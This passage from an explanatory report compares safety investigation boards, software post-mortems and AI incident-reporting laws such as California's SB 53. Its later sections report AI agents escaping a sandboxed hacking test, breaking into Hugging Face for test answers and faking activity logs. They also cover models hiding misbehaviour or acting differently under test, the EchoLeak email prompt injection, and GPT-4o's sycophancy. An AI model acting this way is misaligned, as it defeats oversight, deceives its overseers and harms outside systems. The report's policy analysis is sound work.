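Persistence requires a board that still exists and can make decisions. By law the CSB should have five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. It has had two since July 2025, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). If the two disagree, the vote is tied and the board cannot act. If one leaves, the remaining member can approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. One member's five-year term, the first to expire, began in February 2022, so without a new appointment the CSB could soon lose the power to issue recommendations.

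The vacancies had not stopped the CSB's work by late 2026. According to its published totals, it issued 36 recommendations and closed 30 between September 30, 2025 and October 2026. The greater threat was the White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026, which would have closed the agency, as would several proposals in Donald Trump's first term.

In England, the government plans to abolish HSSIB as a separate body and move its work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. In July 2026, a Commons committee was considering the Health Bill that would do this. Ministers argue that too many public bodies, around 40, have a formal role in patient safety, and that they produce too many recommendations that nobody is responsible for carrying out. Jenkin replied that HSSIB had made only 56 recommendations, compared with about 1,400 from 30 public inquiries.

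The plan also puts investigators inside a regulator, which most countries avoid in aviation. Jenkin asked how investigators could then find that the regulator's own inspections were harming patients. Titcombe reports that the commission itself has warned of serious conflicts of interest. The health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, told MPs that the investigators would remain expert and full-time, and that the bill would make disclosing what witnesses tell them no easier than it is now. But the regulator's chief executive would probably decide whether to disclose it. Staff who distrust that arrangement may tell investigators less, which would lead to weaker recommendations.

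Abolishing a board can also end follow-up on the recommendations it has already made. The CSB had 129 still open in October 2026. If it closed and no other agency took them over, their recipients would have nobody to answer to, as happens when a public inquiry ends.

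## How far does the accident record carry over to software and AI?

Most of the evidence on recommendations comes from aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals. Ordinary software is a closer comparison, because AI systems are software and their developers review failures much as other software companies do. Cybersecurity is also a useful comparison because the United States has already tried to copy the NTSB there.

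### Blameless post-mortems

After engineers restore a failed online service, they write a post-mortem. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes how Google keeps its post-mortems blameless by asking why the system allowed a mistake instead of who made it. Engineers consider whether a new employee, or a tired one at four in the morning, could have done the same. Air accident investigators avoid blame mainly so that witnesses will talk. Google's engineers also avoid it because blaming one person does not stop the next from making the same mistake.

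Google wants every action item to have an owner, a narrow scope and a clear end point. One of its examples of a poor item is telling an engineer to check a database's structure before updating it. The better version is an automatic check that runs before any such update. This replaces a weak action with a strong one, which can be easier in software because an engineer may need only a few lines of code, while a hospital has to buy scanners.

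Google still struggles with follow-up, which Lunney and colleagues call the most common shortcoming in the thousands of post-mortems they have reviewed. On average, engineers closed urgent action items faster than minor ones. But among the items still open, those with the second-highest priority were almost as old as those with the lowest. Some companies set deadlines. PagerDuty's *Accountability* says the company, which sells incident-response software, gives its own engineers 15 days for high-priority items after the most severe incidents. It doesn't say how often they meet that target.

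### What happened to 1,362 action items

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports, task lists and code changes. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) uses these records to follow 1,362 action items from 477 incident reports written between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 411 (30 percent) linked to no task or code change, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone started on them.

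About 60 percent of the items linked to a task, and the researchers found 810 public tasks through these links. By spring 2025, engineers had finished 588 of them (73 percent) and abandoned 88, usually because circumstances had changed, while 134 were still open. The comparable completion rate for the NTSB's recent aviation recommendations was 43 percent.

But the 73 percent leaves out every item without a task. If engineers finished items with tasks at the same rate as the tasks themselves, only 44 percent of all action items (0.6 × 73) would have a completed task on record, plus some of the tenth or so that linked directly to a code change. The true share of completed items is probably higher, since engineers may do small jobs without recording them.

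The post-incident tasks that Wikimedia's engineers closed took a median of 68 days, while closed NTSB aviation recommendations took nearly four years on average. But Wikimedia's other tasks took a median of only 29 days, even though engineers gave post-incident work higher priority. Apart from a few emergencies, priority made no measurable difference to how long a task stayed open. In a sample of mostly slow tasks, engineers had sometimes finished the urgent part and left the rest, lacked the right expertise, or been busy with other work. They had forgotten several tasks, in some cases because nobody clearly owned them.

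*Why I don't like discussing action items during incident reviews* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that teams already have strong incentives to prevent a recurrence. Its author often sees teams finish action items before the review meeting, and would rather use the meeting to help people understand what happened. The Wikimedia data only partly support this argument. Engineers closed a quarter of the finished or abandoned tasks within about eight days, but another quarter stayed open for more than 447 days.

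Pope and Sillito counted a change as complete once it entered the code repository and did not check whether it reached the live service. Their completion figures therefore don't measure whether the fixes worked, and neither do the safety boards' closure figures.

### Do the same failures come back?

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of incidents in a Microsoft service that delivers about 150 billion emails a day. Of the 653 incidents, 163 (25 percent) had a new category of root cause. The rest fell into categories that engineers had seen before, and 94 percent of these recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. In one category, invalid customer settings held up messages 11 times in 15 days.

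Many organisations could not make a lasting fix that quickly. If a fix took 68 days, Wikimedia's median, most of these repeats would come before it. Chen and colleagues suggest that engineers sometimes left the underlying cause unresolved, but also that some incidents came from outside services that kept failing. A category such as "full disk" can also cover many separate faults, so a repeat doesn't always mean engineers failed to learn.

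Frequent failures make it easier to test a fix. If a fault recurs every few days, a team can learn within weeks whether its fix worked, whereas an investigation board may wait decades for evidence about a rare disaster. A fix can also help without preventing every recurrence. After a fault in the automation that takes machines out of service, Google's engineers spent several weeks adding checks. A similar incident happened three years later, but Google's *Postmortem Culture* reports that the action items from the first had greatly reduced its reach.

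Companies can also misread their own records. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues analysed 2,051 serious incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud services and found an average of about 3.6 contributing factors per incident. Microsoft's engineers had normally given each incident a single root-cause label, and in a sample of 1,241 post-mortems, 29 percent of the labels were wrong.

Even a correct label could leave out most of an incident's causes. One service failed after a customer sent it 60 times the traffic it could handle, and the engineer labeled the cause as load. But the service also had no limit on traffic from one customer, failed to release resources after errors, and had no automatic early warning. Dogga and colleagues point out that engineers can often prevent such an incident by removing one or a few of its causes.

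### An NTSB for cyber incidents

*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) proposed adapting aviation's methods to cybersecurity. The proposal came out of a four-month workshop with more than 70 experts (Shostack, *Lesson-learning workstream*). It called for investigators to publish their reports and to look for contributing factors instead of a single root cause. It also called for them to examine security products that failed to stop an attack, which they rarely do. But most cyber incidents leave "no explosion or crash site", as *Learning from Cyber Incidents* puts it, so a board first has to discover that something happened.

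By then the US government was already setting up the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) under a 2021 executive order. The CSRB was an advisory body of officials and outside experts, loosely modelled on the NTSB. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes the three reviews it completed.

| Review | What had happened | What the board recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j | Log4j, a widely used software component, had a serious flaw | Better reporting and threat monitoring, and changes in security culture |
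| Lapsus$ | A hacking group broke into large organisations by simple methods | Logins that resist phishing, and better security at phone companies |
| Microsoft Exchange Online | In 2023, Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' accounts | An overhaul of company security, and more openness about incidents |

Microsoft gave the clearest response. In March 2024 the board concluded that the company could have prevented the theft, and criticised its security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene considers this a major success, but Greene helped create the board and later sat on it. An instruction to staff is also a weak action, though it may lead to stronger ones.

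The other recommendations are harder to trace because we have no acceptance rate for the CSRB and many of them were too broad to check easily. Greene suggests that the staff of a revived board could track recommendations between reviews, as NTSB staff do.

Greene also thinks the board was too close to CISA, the federal agency that helps companies defend themselves against hackers. The board sent its recommendations through CISA's director, so companies tended to see it as part of the agency. In late 2024, after Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into US telecommunications companies, victims worried that CISA would pass whatever they told it to the board, and Greene had to keep assuring them that it would not. A plane crash is over by the time investigators arrive, but hackers may still be inside a network when a review starts, and the board had begun this one while companies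 were still dealing with the intrusion.

### The empty board

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, partway through their Salt Typhoon review. The Department of Homeland Security's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that new members could not simply have picked up the review where the old ones stopped. In May 2025 a group of senators asked the department to re-establish the board, according to Senator Warner's office (2025).

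The administration left the founding order in force, so it could have appointed new members without a new law. But the seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had serious outages within six days. Officials linked none of the outages to hackers. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the institutions largely investigated themselves. Microsoft wrote its own post-mortem, and the FAA worked with the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the affected sites. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) accepts that such explanations may be accurate, but calls them self-serving and wants an independent investigation.

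Nothing has replaced the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describe two proposals from that autumn. The CSRB's history shows that if an AI board is set up by executive order, a later administration can dismiss all its members without asking Congress.

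### How AI differs

Many failures of AI services are ordinary software failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers incidents at Microsoft. Of these, 50 percent showed up as poor performance, 36 percent as failed deployments, and 14.5 percent involved invalid output from the model. The software record applies fairly directly to the performance and deployment failures.

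Even so, AI incidents were harder to notice and fix. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38 percent of them, compared with 14 percent of incidents in other services, and engineers took about 70 percent longer to bring AI incidents under control.

The table shows where the differences between AI and older industries should affect a recommendation.

| Difference | Stage affected | Likely effect |
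|---|---|---|
| Harmful output may leave no visible damage | Noticing the incident | Harder |
| Systems can log almost everything they do | Investigating | Easier, while the logs last |
| Nobody may know why a trained model behaved as it did | Finding causes and drafting | Harder |
| Few companies develop the leading models | Choosing recipients and tracking replies | Easier |
| A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once | Carrying out the fix | Easier |
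| Developers replace models quickly | Investigating and carrying out the fix | Harder to investigate, easier to introduce a new design |
| A model may behave differently under test | Checking the fix before closure | Harder |
| Rivals keep their findings secret | Spreading the lesson | Harder |

### Faster fixes, better logs and fewer recipients

A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for everyone in one step. It can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. But when the FAA ordered a second lock on the DHC-3, it had to allow time for work on every aircraft.

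A developer loses this advantage when it lets people download a model, because it can't recall their copies. The Log4j flaw was similar. It was in so many products that Greene expects it to remain a problem for a generation or more. Central updates can also spread a mistake to everyone, as happened in April 2025 when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Logs could give AI investigators more evidence than a crash usually leaves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. A complete log would contain the agent's instructions, the web pages it read, its actions, and the reasoning it wrote out. But this reasoning can be misleading, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

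The logs may also be gone before anyone looks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Thirty days is far longer than the two hours on most cockpit voice recorders, but a crash is obvious at once, while an agent's mistake might go unnoticed for months. Longer storage would help investigators but reduce users' privacy.

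There are only a few leading AI developers, so a board could easily see which of them had not replied. Responsibility can still be unclear, because other companies often supply an agent's tools and the software around the model. A small industry also has few independent experts. Members of the CSRB often had to withdraw from reviews because of their links to technology companies, and an AI board would probably have the same problem.

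### When the cause is inside the model

Investigators could attribute the DHC-3 crash to a missing lock ring, but when GPT-4o became too flattering, even OpenAI was unsure why. It suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. Ezell and colleagues describe the scientific understanding of such causes as preliminary. If investigators can't identify the cause, they may make a vague recommendation, such as "improve training", which a developer could easily claim to have implemented.

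They can still recommend something specific if they look beyond the model. As with the overloaded Azure service, removing one contributing factor may be enough. If an agent deletes files it shouldn't, for example, the developer can block it from deleting anything without a person's approval. This strong action works even if no one understands the agent's behaviour, although it makes the agent less useful. Adding "do not delete files" to the system prompt is closer to a reminder for hospital staff, because it works only if the model follows it.

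### Replacement, testing and secrecy

To reconstruct an incident, investigators may need the same version of the model with the same settings and surrounding software. The DHC-3 case took more than three and a half years from crash to closure, and an AI developer could withdraw a model much sooner. A board might then close its recommendation as no longer applicable, even if the developer had trained the next model in the same way. Investigators could ask the developer to keep a copy of the model until they finish, and could write recommendations about the training or testing process instead of one model.

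Rapid replacement can also help new rules take effect sooner. A rule that covers only new aircraft, like the one on 25-hour voice recorders, takes years to reach most of the fleet. A similar rule for new AI models could reach most users much faster, unless people keep using old downloaded copies.

Checking whether a fix works is harder if a model responds differently to inputs that resemble a test, whereas a lock holds an actuator together whether or not an inspector is watching. Training can also hide a problem. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that models penalised for reasoning about how to cheat on a task could learn to hide the misbehaviour. A developer that checked only the written reasoning might then close the action item as a success. Evaluation was already the weakest stage in Drupsteen and colleagues' survey of ordinary companies, which did not have these problems.

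AI developers also have little incentive to share what they learn from failures. Kenmore Air could send its DHC-3 repair kits to other operators at little cost, but an AI developer that explains a failure may reveal how it trains its models or expose itself to legal claims. Public databases of AI incidents don't make up for this, because they rely on news coverage and voluntary reports and usually lack logs. Each developer may therefore have to experience the same failure before learning from it.

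### How to analyse an AI incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes both the analysis of single incidents and the analysis of patterns across many as still at an early stage in AI safety. It also warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. For example, if many incidents are mislabelled, as some Azure incidents were, a count of causes may lead a company to fix the wrong things.

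For single incidents involving agents, Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and system prompt.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice or understand information, choose a sensible action, or carry it out. The researchers use the term to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

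EchoLeak was a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending an email with hidden instructions. The software around the model failed to filter out the instructions, and the model followed them. Public information did not show whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but without the logs and the details of the change, outsiders could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

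The three categories leave out much about the company that built the agent, such as its deadlines, staffing and management. Investigators who used only these categories might stop at the agent's error, much as many hospital investigators stop at the nurse's. Carl Macrae, who also studied the problems with healthcare recommendations, developed a broader framework by re-examining the public investigation reports on a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian (*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, 2022). It covers structural, organisational, technological, cultural and epistemic sources of risk, the last meaning gaps in what people know about the system. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) extended the framework to AI in healthcare.

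The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash is encouraging because it shows that an ordinary safety board can produce useful findings about an AI system. But a car crash happens in public and leaves wreckage, and the NTSB could legally demand evidence. An investigator looking into an AI agent's mistake on a company's private servers may have neither advantage.

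## What must AI developers report, and must anyone act on it?

People outside an AI developer can't investigate an incident until they learn about it, usually from the news or the developer's own announcement. The European Union and several US states now also require developers to report some serious incidents to the government, but it is much less clear what the government must do with those reports.

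### Catalogues built from the news

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, write their entries from news stories, court filings and other public documents. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, real harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. The editors then write a description of about 500 characters, but they don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

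The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of April 2026 its numbering had reached 1,470, with 109 new entries in three months, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). This growth doesn't show that AI harm has doubled, partly because some of the 109 were older events that Atherton found by searching Balkan news sources.

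The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor still misses anything journalists don't cover. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the stories into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of the coverage fell over time. Those harms may have become rarer, or journalists may have turned to newer topics.

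### Missing causes and remedies

Both catalogues are more useful for establishing that something happened than for finding out why. The AI Incident Database has four core fields, for the system, its developer, its user and the people harmed, but none for the cause or the remedy. Editors sensibly leave out technical claims that their sources don't establish, but news stories seldom establish why a model behaved as it did.

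Editors can attach a response to an entry, such as a correction, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. But they don't have to, and a response doesn't show whether the problem was fixed. The database doesn't track recommendations or their recipients, so nobody could use it to calculate anything like the NTSB's acceptance rate.

The database also contains little about what happens inside AI developers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the entries, lists only 2 percent of incidents as occurring before the system's release. People caused 51 percent of the incidents intentionally, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. Records of deepfake fraud help the police and banks, but they do little to explain why an AI agent might ignore its instructions.

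This gap exists partly because the database defines near misses narrowly. Editors normally exclude model errors that occur only in testing and dangerous behaviour that a built-in safeguard stopped. In aviation, by contrast, two aircraft that avoid a collision only because of a cockpit warning clearly count as a near miss. The narrower rule keeps the database manageable, but it leaves out many events from which developers could learn before anyone is hurt.

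### The reporting laws

A legal duty to report could reveal incidents that the press would never discover. The table covers the main rules in force or scheduled as of December 2026. The California entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). The entries for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

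| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Nothing by law |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest disruptions | The national authority where it happened | Set by each member state | Nothing by law |
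| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident, including one the developer reasonably believes has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A yearly report on AI safety |

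The American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to Dunne (2026), Illinois is the only US jurisdiction that requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices.

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching it since August 2026.

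The EU's code of practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for developers that choose to sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Their reports should also include an analysis of the root cause, which none of the American laws requires in a basic report.

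Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 73 depends, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

A federal law could override the state rules, but Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The accountancy firm KPMG warns that state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to contest some of them in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require developers to report anything to the state.

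### The break-in that California's law did not cover

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a system without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident on July 21.

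SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
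- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three. Arnold and Llerena examine the fourth. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. The test was designed to provoke hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met too. A materially higher catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show.

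On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a developer may need the results of an investigation to tell whether it has to report.

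A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable in general, because an office that received reports of every minor breach could be as swamped as the English hospitals with their hundreds of recommendations. But this breach was not minor, and reporting it would have taken OpenAI little effort, since SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

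The threshold also excludes events that a government would presumably want to know about. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. The Act's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes theft that leads only to property damage.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so all three states have the same gap. New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents that fall outside the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, and that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53 either.

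Europe's rule has a similar problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers may be part of the reason.

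### What happens after a report

The accident record suggests asking whether any reporting rule also requires someone to investigate, make recommendations, respond to them, and check the result. California requires none of these steps.

The Office of Emergency Services must review each report from a developer and may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand logs or interview staff. A developer that learns more after filing its report may amend it, but doesn't have to. Fifteen days will often be too short to find an incident's cause, so the state might never learn it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

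SB 53 has one indirect way to make a developer act. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to investigate every incident and complete the fixes by a deadline, the attorney general could enforce that promise. But companies write their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

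SB 53 comes closest to imposing a duty to respond in its protections for employees. If a worker whose job includes addressing the risk of critical safety incidents anonymously warns a large developer about a serious danger, the company must update that worker every month on its investigation and on what it has done. The law doesn't require similar updates to the state after an incident report.

According to the New York State Senate, the state's new office will enforce the RAISE Act, write rules, collect fees from developers and publish a yearly report. The Senate does not list investigating incidents among the office's duties, but the office may be able to use its rule-making power to ask for more detail without a new law. In Illinois, an auditor could notice that a company had ignored its own procedures after an incident, but an audit of general safety practices does not replace an investigation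 of what went wrong.

The EU has the most extensive requirements. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve evidence that a quick update could destroy. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

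For general-purpose models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, Article 55 requires developers to report possible corrective measures along with the incident. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require changes. But it doesn't have to use these powers after an incident, and, as a regulator, it has the conflict of interest that separate investigation boards are meant to avoid.

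Even under Article 73, the company investigates its own incident, as it would in a post-mortem, and nobody has to turn the findings into recommendations for other developers. A national authority could get one company to fix a fault while its competitors kept selling systems with the same fault.

### What authorities have published so far

California has opened a confidential online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state has not published how many reports it has received. Its first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no summary filed so far. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to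 date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The first summary may not settle this, because it will contain only anonymised and combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. If it shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, the reporting threshold was too high, or developers broke the law by not reporting. It would help to know how often developers decided not to report, and why, but SB 53 doesn't require them to record those decisions.

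This is a weakness in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that regulating AI too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to help by giving policymakers better information for later laws. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

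The state's annual review of SB 53 won't necessarily address this. The Act requires the Department of Technology to advise on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

On November 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing and letting the state order a dangerous model to be shut down. These proposals are not yet law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Wider reporting would alert the state to more such incidents, and the power to shut down a model could limit the damage from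 the next one, but neither would require anyone to work out why the incidents keep happening.

### Should incident reports be confidential?

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The Act's stated reason for the exemption is that publishing a report could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. For example, if a model has found a way into a widely used program, publishing the details before there is a fix would help attackers.

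Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information can attract more scrutiny than one that stays silent. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave an account that people could then question in detail.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can use it to report mistakes and near misses. The FAA put NASA in charge because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

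NASA keeps the identities of people who report near misses confidential. It removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database, so a pilot can learn from another pilot's mistake without knowing who made it. After an accident, the NTSB publishes its findings, its recommendations and the recipients' replies.

California's system differs in almost every respect. It mainly collects reports of incidents that have already caused serious harm, which aviation investigates in public. It collects few reports of near misses, for which confidentiality would be most useful. Reporting an incident doesn't protect a developer from penalties, and the attorney general, who enforces the Act, may handle the reports. Company lawyers are therefore likely to keep reports short.

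NASA's method would not be simple to copy. There are so many pilots that removing a name from a report usually protects the person who filed it. But there are only a few frontier developers, so readers of a report about an agent breaking into another company during a hacking test could probably guess which developer was responsible. Anonymity would work better for individual employees, because their names matter less to the lesson than the company's systems do.

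One argument for publication is that outsiders can find things the government would miss. Arnold and Llerena describe how, within days, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors raised useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in. These included how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the attack and whether there had been earlier warnings. A small state office may not have the staff to think of all these questions, and under SB 53 it couldn't compel OpenAI to answer them.

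Publishing reports also lets people see whether the government has acted on them. The official list of organisations that failed to reply to coroners would be impossible if coroners' reports were secret. If the Office of Emergency Services reviewed a report about a serious fault and took no further action, the public might find out only after a second incident. Secrecy is easier to justify when an independent body has to investigate and follow up, and California has no such body for AI.

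The best arguments for secrecy concern particular details or a limited period, so they don't justify keeping the whole report confidential forever. Officials could withhold details of an unfixed software flaw until the developer repairs it, and could permanently protect trade secrets and employees' names. They could still publish what happened, what the developer believes caused it and what it has promised to change. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to share information with the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate, and want clear confidentiality rules so developers know what will stay private.

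## What have AI developers promised after incidents, and has it been done?

No board tracks the fixes that AI developers promise in their post-mortems, so outsiders have to find their own evidence that the companies kept their promises. The judgements below use four labels:

- **Confirmed:** people outside the company can see the fix or its result.
- **Reported:** the company says it has made the fix or is making it, and outsiders can't check.
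- **Not done:** there is evidence that the company missed or dropped the promise.
- **Unknown:** public information doesn't settle whether the company acted.

A second failure doesn't change the label, because a company can keep its promise and still fail again.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering, fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

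OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timetable and explains why the company released the update. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the test scores looked good and a small group of users liked the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI published two lists of fixes within days. The first, in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was mainly about the model, including its training and system prompt. The second was about how the company decides what to release, and it had six items:

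- treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block its release
- let volunteers try some updates early
- give hands-on testing more weight
- improve the company's tests and user trials
- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The second list was closer to double-loop learning, because OpenAI questioned its assumption that a model with good scores and happy users is ready for release. The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process.

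None of the six items had an owner or a deadline, and most had no clear end point. Giving hands-on testing more weight is a weak action that only OpenAI's staff could verify. The promise to block releases is firmer because it applies even when user trials go well.

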